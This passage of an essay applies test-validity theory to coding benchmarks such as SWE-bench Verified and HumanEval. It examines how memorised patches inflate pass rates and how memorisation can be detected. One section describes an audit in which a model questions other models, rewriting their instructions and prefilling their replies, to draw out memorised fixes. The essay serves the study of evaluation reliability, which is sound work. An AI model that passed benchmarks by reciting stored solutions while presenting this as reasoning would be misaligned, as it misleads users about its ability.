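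### People pass tests by remembering too

Holding memorisation against a model may seem unfair, because we accept results that people achieve by remembering. Students revise from past papers, and experienced programmers recognise bugs they have fixed before.

People who design tests for humans worry that test-takers may have seen the questions before. Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, studied three well-known puzzles that psychologists use to measure whether people question their first thought. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but actually costs 5. Of 142 volunteers, the 73 who said they had seen at least one of the puzzles before scored an average of 2.36 out of 3, and the rest averaged 1.48. Haigh concluded that the test may no longer be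 valid for people who know it.

The comparison has the same weakness as the one between contaminated and clean questions. Haigh did not randomly assign people to see the puzzles beforehand, and people who come across them may be better at them anyway. In earlier research by Chandler and colleagues, which Haigh cites, people who had taken part in more online studies did much better on the standard puzzles (a correlation of 0.79) but hardly any better on a reworded version (0.04). If they had simply been better reasoners, they should have done better on both.

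Exposure does not always make so much difference. *Feedback, fairness, and validity* examined 199 medical school exams from a period when the schools began to disclose questions after use and then reuse some of them. Reused, disclosed questions grew from none to 48.4% of the total, while the average difficulty coefficient (higher means easier) stayed between 0.70 and 0.76. One possible reason is that there were thousands of questions, and learning the answers to that many would teach a student a fair amount of medicine. Matton and colleagues similarly concede that, for code, it does not matter whether a model memorises or generalises if its training data covers most of a domain. That might be true of short interview-style exercises, but it is much less plausible for bugs in large codebases, which vary far more.

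In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is evidence of general ability in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can expect them to learn other things too. A machine's developers can produce the same skill with enough training data, which masks how well the system generalises. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is a perfectly good measure if the task itself is the goal.

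Chollet also argues that skill at any single task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself about acquiring new skills. The case against recalled answers doesn't depend on that strong a claim, only on the fact that a model can store many exact solutions. Hardly any programmer could memorise hundreds of patches word for word, so one who passed most of SWE-bench Verified would almost certainly have learned a lot about debugging. A model might pass many of the same tasks by recalling stored patches, having learned much less.

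A good mark would mislead us about a student who has memorised a leaked answer sheet, just as it would about a model that reproduces training code. This differs from a programmer recognising a type of bug, because the programmer can use that knowledge again. Haigh recommends asking people whether they have seen the puzzles before, and excluding those who have or analysing them separately. Outsiders who test a commercial model can seldom inspect its training data, so they usually have to judge what it has seen from the code it writes.

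## The view that it depends on what the score is used to claim

The defence of recalled code is strongest when someone only wants to know whether a patch works, and the criticism is strongest when they want to predict how a model will do on code it has never seen. These positions conflict only if a pass rate has a single meaning, which most specialists in psychological and educational testing would deny.

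### Validating an inference, not a test

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Some inferences from a test score can be valid while others are not. Suppose students who score high on a questionnaire also tend to have sweaty palms when they hear they have failed an exam. A psychologist can use the score to predict the sweating without explaining the connection. But calling the questionnaire a measure of anxiety takes more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead.

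In this example, sweating is a criterion, an outcome researchers can measure directly, and anxiety is a construct, an attribute they can only infer. Similarly, the claim that a coding model "fixes 65% of our bugs" is about a criterion, while the claim that it "is good at debugging" is about a construct. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may care about something that a block test predicts. Likewise, a company could ignore how a model passed SWE-bench if the scores reliably predicted the model's results on the company's own bugs.

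This is now the accepted view. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes a similar definition from the standards of three American professional associations.

Recall causes the kind of problem that the psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), calls "construct-irrelevant easiness", in which something unrelated to the attribute of interest makes a test easier for some people. For example, some candidates may already know the passage in a reading test well, or a performer may have already practised the music in a sight-reading exercise. The scores are then too high as measures of reading or sight-reading, even though every answer and note is correct.

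Messick also warns that people disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American maths teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, knowing Django's source code by heart is irrelevant to a claim that a model can reason, but very relevant to a claim that it can maintain Django.

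### Validity as cause and effect

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this standard view. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer would be valid because heat makes the mercury expand, whatever anyone does with the reading. Validity is then a fact about how the test works, and evidence only helps us find out whether a test is valid.

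Suppose the attribute being measured is the ability to fix bugs by reasoning. A model that reproduces a memorised patch would submit the same code however well or badly it could reason. The task therefore does not measure that model's reasoning, although it may measure the reasoning of another model that never saw the patch. On the causal account, this holds even where inflation is zero, because the pass rate then matches the model's ability only by chance.

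The account is less useful for judging a whole benchmark. If a model recalls 100 of 500 patches, its reasoning still affects its results on the other 400. That satisfies the literal definition, which does not require reasoning to be the only cause of the score, so the benchmark would count as valid even though it overstates what the model can do.

Borsboom and colleagues' account also requires that the attribute exist, and "coding ability" may just be a label for several skills that don't always go together. An evaluator who starts from a practical use can leave that question open. But validity still depends partly on the claim in their account, because a test is valid only for a particular attribute. The same benchmark could be a poor test of reasoning and a good test of memory for famous bug fixes.

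### Applying validity theory to language models

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply the orthodox view to AI. They hold that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluators measured. Their example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score might support the claim that a model can answer such questions, that it can answer specialised science questions in general, or that it has a general ability to reason.

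The claim about multiple-choice questions depends mainly on whether GPQA covers the subjects properly and whether the results hold in other settings. The claim about general reasoning also requires evidence that the test measures more than specialist knowledge and memorisation, and Salaudeen and colleagues are unsure whether it does. They do not conclude that GPQA is useless, since a benchmark that cannot support a broad claim may still support a narrower one.

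Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Their advice on contamination depends on the ability being tested. For many abilities, they write, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether it is right, and in those cases memorising even part of an answer can undermine the result. Producing a working patch need not be one of these abilities, but reasoning clearly is. They give "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning" as an example of how a designer might mark the limits of a disputed term.

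### Coaching and leaked questions

People who set exams for humans have long had to decide what a score means when a candidate has prepared for the test. Cronbach and Meehl recall the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's view that a test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, but a poor measure if coaching improves only the score.

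So a rise in the score after coaching doesn't show whether the coaching was helpful, and the examiner has to look at the pupil's other work. Models can be checked in the same way. The exercises that improved a model's HumanEval score but not its score on Matton and colleagues' new test look like the unhelpful kind of coaching. If training on old Django fixes also made a model better at repairing other software, Gulliksen's distinction would give no reason to discount the improvement.

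Leaked questions are a more direct comparison. When job applicants casually share questions from an employment test, scores rise by a small to moderate amount. This increase is probably a poor guide to the size of the effect in language models, because an applicant who hears about a few questions from a friend still has to answer them, whereas a model may have trained on the full text of the solution many times.

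### From a score to a claim

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats the use of a test score as an argument with several steps, each of which can fail. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on testing, sets out what each step assumes. Scoring assumes the mark captures what the candidate did. Generalisation assumes the total reflects how the candidate would do across the whole area the test covers. Extrapolation assumes the total also reflects performance in real life. A further step leads from the score to a decision.

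*Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) explains that Kane distinguishes generalisation, which covers the tasks that a test might reasonably have included, from extrapolation, which covers the wider domain beyond them. In a driving test, an examiner generalises by assuming that the candidate would have driven as well on another local route, and extrapolates by assuming that the candidate will drive well alone, at night, in the rain. A candidate who has rehearsed the test route turn by turn may earn a fair mark for that drive, but the mark is weak evidence of how they would drive on any other route.

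The claim that a particular patch fixes a particular issue relies only on the scoring step, so recall does not undermine it. The same is true of a claim about a whole benchmark run, such as "the model produced working patches for 71% of these 500 issues". Such claims can be false if the tests are bad, whether or not the model has seen the code before.

### Other popular open-source code

Someone might use the score to claim that the model will do as well on other popular open-source software. Recall weakens that claim only if the model has memorised more of the benchmark than of the other software.

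In the earlier example, a model scored 71% instead of 65% because it recalled a fifth of the solutions and passed 95% of those tasks. Assume that the new tasks are equally hard. If e is the share of benchmark tasks whose solutions it recalls and f the share of new ones, then:

reported pass rate − pass rate on new tasks = (e − f) × (0.95 − 0.65)

If the model recalls 20% of the new solutions too, f equals e and the claim is exactly right. The benchmark score still contains 6 points of inflation, but this is not an error for this purpose because the results on the new work will contain the same inflation. The model will pass 68% of the new tasks if f is 10%, and 65% if f is zero.

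The value of f depends on the new tasks. For old bugs in well-known projects, it might be fairly close to e, though benchmark tasks probably appear in more places online. For unfixed bugs, f is close to zero, because the model has no finished patch to recall unless the bug duplicates an older one.

Generalisation can also fail for reasons unrelated to recall. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmark articles relied entirely on readily available data, and another 27% did so in part. They give the example of a maths exam that uses easy numbers because calculators are banned, so a good score would not predict results on harder arithmetic. SWE-bench Verified contains many Django tasks, which similarly limits what its scores can predict.

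Consistent scores across runs do not show that a benchmark supports the claim made from it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark can keep producing the same score while missing much of what it should cover. Memorisation may even make scores more consistent, because a model that remembers a patch can reproduce it every time.

### Private and new code

A company that buys a coding model usually wants to know how well it will do on private code, or on a project that doesn't exist yet. Using the score to predict this is extrapolation. The model has not seen the fixes for that code, so f is again about zero, and the 71% is at least 6 points too high.

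Correcting for recalled answers may not lower the score enough to predict how the model would do on a private codebase. The corrected figure of 65% estimates how the model would do on the benchmark if it had never seen the tasks, but it would still know Django, and that knowledge helps less with a private codebase.

The most direct remedy is to check the prediction. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that when people use one measurable result to predict another, the most important evidence is that the two are correlated. A company could run several models on a sample of its own past bugs and compare the results with their benchmark scores. If every model scored about 20 points lower on the company's bugs, the benchmark would be useless as a direct estimate of performance on them but still quite good for choosing a model.

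Such a relationship may not hold for the next model. If that model trains on more of the benchmark's solutions, its score may rise with no change in its results on private code, and the old 20-point correction will be too small. The company would have to repeat the comparison for new models, and by then it might do better to test them only on its own bugs.

How much error is tolerable depends on the decision. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the same evidence may justify going ahead in one setting but not in another. A pass rate that is several points too high matters less to a firm whose programmers review every patch than to one that plans to let the model change a payment system unsupervised.

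### Model A is better than model B

Recall does not necessarily cancel out when two models take the same test. If two musicians sight-read the same piece and one of them practised it last week, we learn little about who sight-reads better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which is about tests of how easily attackers can make AI systems misbehave, argues more generally that using the same procedure on two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison.

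The observed gap between two models' pass rates equals the gap they would have had without exposure, plus the difference in how much exposure inflated each score. Suppose A scores 71% with 6 points of inflation and B scores 68% with 1 point. Without exposure, A would have scored 65% and B 67%, so the published ranking puts them in the wrong order.

Even when two models recall the same solutions, contamination can make them look more alike than they are. Suppose models A and B both recall the same 100 of 500 solutions and pass 95 of those tasks, but without recall A would pass 80% of any group of tasks and B only 50%. Their reported scores are 83% and 59%. The ranking is right, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24 because the weaker model gains more from recall.

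Small gaps between scores may be due to chance even when no model reproduces training code. With 500 tasks and a pass rate of around 70%, chance variation in which tasks the benchmark includes gives each score a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Only 16% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Models have improved since last year

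Comparisons between older and newer models have an extra problem. Newer models usually train on more recent data, and by then a public benchmark's tasks and solutions have had more time to spread online, so a newer model may have seen them more often. Part of the apparent progress may then come from greater exposure to the benchmark.

Exam boards also face this problem when they compare this year's candidates with last year's. They can put some of the same questions in both exams and use the results to place the two sets of scores on one scale. *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* (2015) describes the worry that candidates who have seen these questions before will score too highly, and simulations suggest that knowing questions in advance can badly distort the scale. A fixed public benchmark repeats every question from year to year, and its answers are public too.

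Bean and colleagues think this has happened with GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, and the reviewers conclude that contamination was probably one reason scores had risen over time. They still regard GSM8K as a generally valid test of school maths, which fits their view that a benchmark can support one claim better than another.

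Recall can explain only part of a large rise, though, because it cannot inflate a score by more than the share of tasks whose solutions the model recalls. If scores rise from 30% to 80% in a year and the newer model recalls at most 20% of the solutions, then at least 30 of the 50 points must come from something else, assuming that exposure did not lower the older model's score. Some of those points may come from better tools or more attempts at each task rather than better reasoning. Still, the claim that models have improved is much easier to defend than a claim about exactly how much they have improved, or one that attributes a rise of two or three points to better programming.

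### Can narrowing the claim rescue any score?

One objection is that this view makes it impossible for a benchmark to fail. Whenever someone finds a flaw, the benchmark's defenders can make a narrower claim, until they claim only that a particular model passed particular tests on a particular day, which will always be true but which few people care about.

Cronbach and Meehl argued that researchers who respond to a bad result by reinterpreting what their test measures must support the new interpretation with fresh data before they publish it. Suppose a developer stops claiming that its model will fix private code and claims instead that it will fix new bugs in popular open-source projects. The old score does not establish this narrower claim, so the developer needs results on new open-source bugs. The developer needs no further evidence to claim only that "these patches passed these tests",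 but then it has to stop using the score to predict anything.

Companies also use published scores to make broader claims than the small print suggests. Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce an announcement in which Anthropic used SWE-bench to represent "agentic coding", a much wider skill than repairing old bugs in 12 Python projects. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by four of the same researchers, argues that companies often test narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims, which influence regulation and investment. The brief gives examples but does not measure how often readers are misled. Still, few people who see a score labelled "agentic coding" probably realise that it measures bug repair in projects such as Django.

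How far developers are responsible for such readings is open to argument. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* argues that validity research has concentrated too much on the interpretations test designers intend, and treats how people actually interpret scores as part of validity. Cronbach and Meehl held that a test's author has an ethical duty to prevent unsubstantiated interpretations from passing as truths. Developers cannot prevent every misreading, but they encourage overly general interpretations when they choose a broad label.

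The objection does expose a limit of the view. Someone can accept all of it and still not know whether 71% is a good prediction, because that depends on how many solutions the model recalled and how many of those tasks it could have solved anyway. Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test when practitioners want to rely on it. So if a benchmark's answers have been public for years, anyone who uses the score to predict performance on new code should either show that recall made little difference or test the model on tasks it cannot have memorised.

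## Can recall be told apart from independent solving?

To show that recall made little difference to a score, an evaluator must first find out which solutions the model recalled. Searching the training data is not enough, because a solution can appear there without the model memorising it. Researchers therefore look for signs of recall in what the model writes. They measure how closely its code resembles the reference solution, ask it to recite the fix, withhold information it should need, or have it solve the same task several times.

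All these signs can appear without recall. How much a sign tells us depends on how often a model that had never seen the solution would show it too:

odds of recall after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign, if the model recalled) / P(sign, if it did not)

Suppose an evaluator thinks recall and independent solving are equally likely, then finds that the model's code exactly matches the reference. Assume recall always produces a match. If half of all independent solutions would also match, the probability of recall rises only from 50% to 67%. If one in a thousand would, it rises to 99.9%. Disputes about detection are largely about how often independent solutions would match, which researchers seldom measure.

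### Similarity to the reference solution

Imagine that two people who have never met each write a function to add up the even numbers in a list. The benchmark supplies the function's first line, which calls the list `numbers`. One of them writes:

```
total = 0
for n in numbers:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        total += n
return total
```

Two people write the same five-line program without copying, except that one uses `n` and the other uses `x`. If we count each word, number and symbol as a token, 17 of the 20 tokens are the same, so the programs are 85% alike. If both people had chosen `n`, the programs would have been identical.

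Software researchers would call these two functions a type 2 clone, because only a name differs. Type 1 clones differ only in layout and comments, and type 3 clones have altered statements as well.

Siddiq and colleagues ran a clone detector on five models' answers to HumanEval. For GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, it found type 1 clones of the reference solution on 2.4% of the problems, and clones of any type on 19.5%. They took this as a sign that GPT-3.5 had trained on the solutions. But the detector also found clones on 4.9% of the problems for StarCoder, an open model. They had searched StarCoder's training data and concluded that HumanEval was not in it, so those matches look like false alarms.

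GPT-3.5 also had roughly a 55% chance of solving a problem within ten attempts, compared with 22.5% for StarCoder. This may explain part of the difference in clone rates, because correct answers to short problems tend to look alike. When the researchers corrected mistakes in the prompts, GPT-3.5 solved more problems and its clone rate rose to 25.6%. The corrected prompts were new, so this rise probably came more from better answers than from better recall.

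Similarity checks can also miss recall. A fourth type of clone is code that does the same thing but is written differently. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on finding benchmark tasks in training data, points out that correct solutions to one task may have little text in common. The even-number function, for example, could be a single line, `return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)`. A model might have learned the answer from a version like this, and a comparison with the five-line reference would show very little overlap.

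### How similar are independent solutions?

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, compared successful patches with the reference patches for their own benchmark. Some of its tasks involve refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, and others involve writing tests. They measured the overlap between the lines that each patch added:

Jaccard similarity = lines found in both patches / lines found in either patch

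The two even-number functions contain eight distinct lines between them and share two, so their similarity is only 0.25, although a clone detector would count them as a match. A similarity score therefore means little unless we know how the researchers calculated it.

On the refactoring tasks, the average similarity was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the successful patches share a third to a half of their added lines with the reference, and that the models wrote the rest independently. Their estimate understates the overlap, because two patches of equal length with a similarity of 0.51 have about two thirds of their lines in common. Some patches could also be copies despite these averages. If a fifth of Claude's patches were perfect copies and the others averaged 0.39, the overall average would still be 0.51. Raghavendra and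 colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not rule out memorisation.

An overlap of 0.51 is not good evidence of copying either, because the task may force it. Refactoring often means moving existing lines to another file, and 64% of these tasks specify the interface that the new code must have. Anyone who does such a task properly will add many of the same lines. Writing tests leaves more freedom to choose names, layout and cases, and GPT-5.4's average overlap on those tasks was just 0.08. The same problem affects any measure of shared text, including the 12-token sequences that *E2E-SWE* counts. It is particularly serious for small bug fixes, where sometimes only one line needs to change and there is one obvious way to change it.

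A better test would compare the model's code with several independent human solutions, and those solutions with each other. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) does something like this for an agent that entered 30 past competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website. The researchers paired its programs with 1,350 real solutions. None of the 924,750 pairs exceeded the 95th percentile for pairs of real solutions on both the amount of shared code and the longest matching run. This is good evidence that the agent did not copy those solutions wholesale, although many of the pairs seem to combine programs from different competitions, which would rarely look alike anyway.

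SWE-bench supplies only one human fix for each bug, so it has no baseline for how similar independently written fixes are. To create one, researchers would have to pay programmers to fix the bugs again without looking up the answers.

Without a baseline, the most informative matches are in details that the task does not require, such as an odd variable name or the exact wording of a comment, because independent solutions are less likely to share them. For example, the official username fix keeps the `^` at the start of the pattern, although Grosse had suggested `\A`. A model that also keeps the `^` may be recalling the fix, but keeping it is also the smaller edit, so the match is only weak evidence of recall.

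### Asking a model to recite the fix

In its 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw out details. It could change the other model's instructions, ask in different ways, or write the opening words of the reply for the other model to continue. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong".

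GPT-5 could see the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests, which helped it ask precise questions but also meant that it could give away the answer. If it had asked whether the fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, a "yes" would not have been evidence that the other model remembered the fix. OpenAI therefore had a second judge model check every "strong" case for excessive hints, and people reviewed the transcripts that OpenAI published. The check is useful but not conclusive, because someone has to decide how much help is too much, and small hints can add up over 15 turns. The human questioners in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* reduced the risk of giving away the answer by revealing only parts of the issue text.

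OpenAI also ran its procedure on SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases and no model produced a complete reference patch. If GPT-5 had routinely given the other models the answers, it should have done so there too. Hints from GPT-5 are therefore unlikely to explain most of the strong cases on SWE-bench Verified.

Gemini 3 Flash recited the username fix. This is the clearest of the three published examples of recall, because the prompt contained only the task's identifier. The other two are weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests.

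One of them is Django task 11451, about a login function that queries the database even when it receives no username. Given most of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 produced the two lines that Django's developers had added, which make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. The title does not mention the password, so GPT-5.2 may well have memorised that detail. OpenAI describes the answer as the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the two lines too early, before the code that looks for a username under another field name, such as an email address. Its version would reject some valid logins that the real patch accepts. GPT-5.2's output labelled the patch as approximate, and the model seems to have memorised the content of the fix better than its position.

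The other example comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The prompt described the change in task 13236 and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to quote a comment and the code beneath it, which Claude did correctly. The reference patch deletes those lines, so Claude had recited the old code, which any agent can read in the codebase when it starts the task. OpenAI presents this as recall of the change, but it shows only that Claude had memorised part of Astropy. Claude need not have known the fix, because the prompt had already said what the change did.

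A model can be familiar with a codebase without having memorised the answer to a particular task, and that familiarity can help it fix bugs that nobody has fixed before. An evaluator who treats every accurate quotation from the codebase as a leaked answer will overestimate how many answers the model has memorised.

A model's failure to recite a fix is only weak evidence that it has not memorised the fix. The model may refuse, or the questioner may not find the right prompt. Some memorised code may appear only when the prompt contains the lines that precede it, the method Al-Kaswan and colleagues used in their tests. OpenAI also left reasoning models out of its audit, so the results do not directly show what those models have memorised.

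### Guessing the file without seeing the code

Liang and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic too little information. The models received a project's name and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and had to name a file that the reference patch changes. The table shows how often they were right. The last column leaves out issues that mention a file path or contain an import statement, which could give the answer away.

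| Source of the issues | Range across ten models | OpenAI o3 | OpenAI o3, no path or import in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 43–59% | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 46–56% | 55% | 47% |

The highest score on the outside projects is 53% in the paper's summary and 56% in its chart, but the gap is large with either figure.

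A high score on its own would prove little, because people who know a project can often guess where a bug is. In the username task, Grosse even reports that the two validators are in `contrib.auth.validators`. A simple filter for file paths could easily miss this module name, which anyone familiar with Python can turn into the path `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`.

The newer issues are better evidence. The models did about as well on recent issues from SWE-bench's 12 projects as on issues from unrelated projects. If they had done well on SWE-bench because they knew those projects, that knowledge should have helped with the recent issues too. This suggests that they had seen the older issues or their fixes. Liang and colleagues also argue that the models have learned habits peculiar to the 12 projects, but the similar scores on newer and outside issues give this little support. Alternatively,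 newer bugs may be harder to locate, for example because they involve files that did not exist when the models were trained.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 and 3.7. The two models saw only the issue text, and they named every file in the fix for 63–65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks but only 8–19% of tasks from BeetleBox and SWE-rebench. Part of this gap may reflect the size of the fixes, since it is easier to name every file when there is only one. The gap was still substantial when a single correct file was enough, with the models scoring 71–73% on SWE-bench Verified and 30–45% on the others.

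The gap shrank when the models also saw a list of the project's files. They then named at least one correct file for 82–84% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 60–87% of the other tasks, and they did just as well on the SWE-rebench issues from January 2025 as on SWE-bench Verified. So an issue and a list of file names are often enough to find a correct file without remembering the fix. Prathifkumar and colleagues say their test should be logically impossible to solve, which is too strong. Their comparison is still useful, because good guesswork ought to work on other projects too.

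Liang and colleagues also tested whether models remembered the code itself. They deleted the functions that each fix had changed and asked the models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude Opus 4's answers also occurred in the fixed functions, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. But a small fix leaves most of a function unchanged, so a model could score well by remembering the old function without knowing the fix.

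In another test, the models saw only the lines just before each change, with no description of the bug. They reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, with Claude Opus 4 scoring highest. This is stronger evidence of memorisation, since a model can hardly reason its way to a fix for a bug it knows nothing about. But some of the blocks may be short and predictable from the lines before them. The researchers did not repeat this test on newer tasks, so we do not know how many matches guesswork alone would produce.

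### Solving the same task several times

A memorised answer might come out the same every time, while reasoning might lead to different solutions. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) tested this idea on nine SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each five times in separate sessions, with no access to its earlier answers. Song set the model's temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in its output, to zero, but the answers could still vary because of small differences in how the computers process each request.

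Song combined the results into a contamination score:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the reference + 0.3 × similarity between attempts + 0.2 × (1 − variation in similarity to the reference)

A score of 0.6 or more counted as a sign of contamination. The login task scored 1.0 and the username task 0.956. On each, Claude gave an identical patch five times, without explaining its reasoning first, and took about five seconds. On the six tasks that Song classed as genuine reasoning, Claude analysed the problem first and took 17 to 21 seconds.

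However, both high-scoring tasks have the solution in the issue text. In *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, Augustin quoted the existing login function, marked where the change should go and suggested the two lines that Django adopted. Although Song calculated the scores from runs in which Claude saw the issue but not the codebase, Claude could still have copied nearly the whole patch from the issue and relied on its memory of Django only for details such as the file's path. Such tasks are common. Song cites a review by Aleithan and colleagues in which 32.67% of successful patches were for issues whose text or comments contained the solution.

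Song chose the three control tasks partly because leading systems solved them less than half the time. An easy task with an obvious answer tends to produce short, quick and uniform patches whether or not the model has memorised it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of memorisation from that of easiness. It needed equally easy tasks from after Claude's training, to see whether Claude's answers to them varied.

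Song reports that the scores perfectly separated contaminated tasks from those solved by genuine reasoning, but the labels were partly based on the scores. Astropy task 13236 was initially suspected of contamination because Claude Opus 4.5 had recited code from it in OpenAI's audit. Song reclassified it as genuine after it scored 0.509. Astropy task 7606 was included because its tests were faulty, but Song reclassified it as contaminated after it scored 0.641. Dividing the tasks at 0.6 guarantees that the scores will separate the two groups. Under the original labels, one of the three suspected tasks scored lower than two of the other six.

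Song suggests that memorisation of task 13236 may have changed between versions of Claude. A simpler explanation is that the earlier version recited only the code that the fix deletes, in which case neither version had necessarily memorised the fix. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches for this task, and none passed the tests.

Task 7606 shows why similar answers are not conclusive evidence of memorisation. Claude's five patches were almost identical to each other but not much like the reference. Song infers that Claude had memorised a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion, but it may have worked out the same fix five times. Varied answers don't rule out memorisation either, because a model could remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently each time. Song acknowledges that nine tasks and one model are a small basis for general claims. For now, repeated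 attempts can show how consistent a model is, but we need other evidence to find out why.

### Remembering a fix and using it

A model that has clearly memorised a fix, as Gemini 3 Flash had, may still solve the task without using it. Similarly, a person who remembers the answer to a crossword clue might still work it out from the clue, and the completed grid would look the same either way.

A model's written reasoning sometimes helps distinguish recall from independent solving. While solving Django task 14725, GPT-5.2 wrote that a parameter called `edit_only` had perhaps been added in version 4.1 or 4.2. The issue did not explicitly ask for this parameter, so the model was clearly drawing on memory. But it remembered a fact from Django's release notes that an experienced Django developer might also know, which is not evidence that it remembered the patch. We learn less from reasoning that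 mentions no such memory, because a model need not write down everything that affects its answer.

Retraining the model without the fix would show directly whether remembering it mattered, but this costs too much for the largest models. The detection methods are much cheaper but can only be used to test narrower claims.

If a model recites a particular fix in detail when given few hints, that can establish that it has memorised the fix. A close match in a real attempt can also establish this, if the patch is long and contains details that neither the issue nor the code suggests. The file-guessing results are good evidence that the models had seen many of the SWE-bench Verified issues or fixes in training, but they cannot be used to identify which correct guesses came from memory. None of these methods can show that a model has not memorised a solution.

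Gemini 3 Flash's recital of the patch for the username task shows that it had memorised the patch. Similar code, a correct file name and five identical attempts would add little evidence, because the issue text makes all of them likely even from a model that has never seen the fix. Gemini could probably have passed without memorising the patch, so the recital is almost no help in estimating how much memorisation inflates its pass rate.

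## How much does prior exposure raise pass rates?

Retraining a large model without the benchmark's tasks costs too much, so researchers estimate how much exposure raises pass rates by comparing the model's results on tasks it has seen with its results on a substitute. The substitute may be other tasks in the same benchmark, tasks that appeared after the model's training data ended, or disguised copies of the seen tasks. Published estimates range from zero to 96 points, and much of that range comes from the choice of substitute.

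### Solutions that turn up in the training data

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections of training data, the Pile and StarCoderData, for the reference solutions to HumanEval and to 500 MBPP problems. The CodeGen-NL models were trained on the Pile, and the StarCoderBase models on StarCoderData. For each solution, they kept the 500 passages with the most similar text. They then ran a plagiarism detector that ignores names and layout on those passages, and took the higher of the text and structure similarity scores. They counted a solution as seen if that score was 100, a perfect match in text or structure.

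The table gives results for the largest model of each family. The last column shows the estimated gain that Singh and colleagues use, which is the pass rate on the whole benchmark minus the pass rate on unseen problems.

| Model and benchmark | Solutions seen | Pass rate, seen | Pass rate, unseen | Pass rate, all | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase, MBPP | 20.8% | 71.2% | 33.8% | 41.6% | 7.8 points |
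| StarCoderBase, HumanEval | 18.9% | 64.5% | 22.6% | 30.5% | 7.9 points |
| CodeGen-NL, MBPP | 3.6% | 50.0% | 18.5% | 19.6% | 1.1 points |
| CodeGen-NL, HumanEval | 12.2% | 60.0% | 8.3% | 14.6% | 6.3 points |

These gains measure how much exposure inflates pass rates only if the seen problems are no easier than the others, and they may well be easier. A simple, popular exercise is likely to appear in many public repositories, and a model is likely to solve it even without having seen it.

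Riddell and colleagues checked this by looking at how CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, did on the same problems. StarCoderData contained solutions to 104 of the MBPP problems, and the Pile contained solutions to only two of those. CodeGen-NL passed 11.5% of the 104 and 21.7% of the rest. The problems in StarCoderBase's training data therefore look harder than average, and the 7.8-point estimate of inflation may be too low. If StarCoderBase would also have done 10 points worse on them without exposure, it would have passed about 24% of them instead of 71%, and exposure would have raised its overall score by about 10 points. This correction is rough because CodeGen-NL is a much weaker model, and different problems may be hard for it.

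The same check gives the opposite result for the 18 MBPP problems in the Pile. Only two of them were in StarCoderBase's training data, yet it passed 55.6% of the 18, compared with 41.1% of the other MBPP problems. The 18 therefore look easier than average, and a similar correction for difficulty removes nearly half of CodeGen-NL's small gain.

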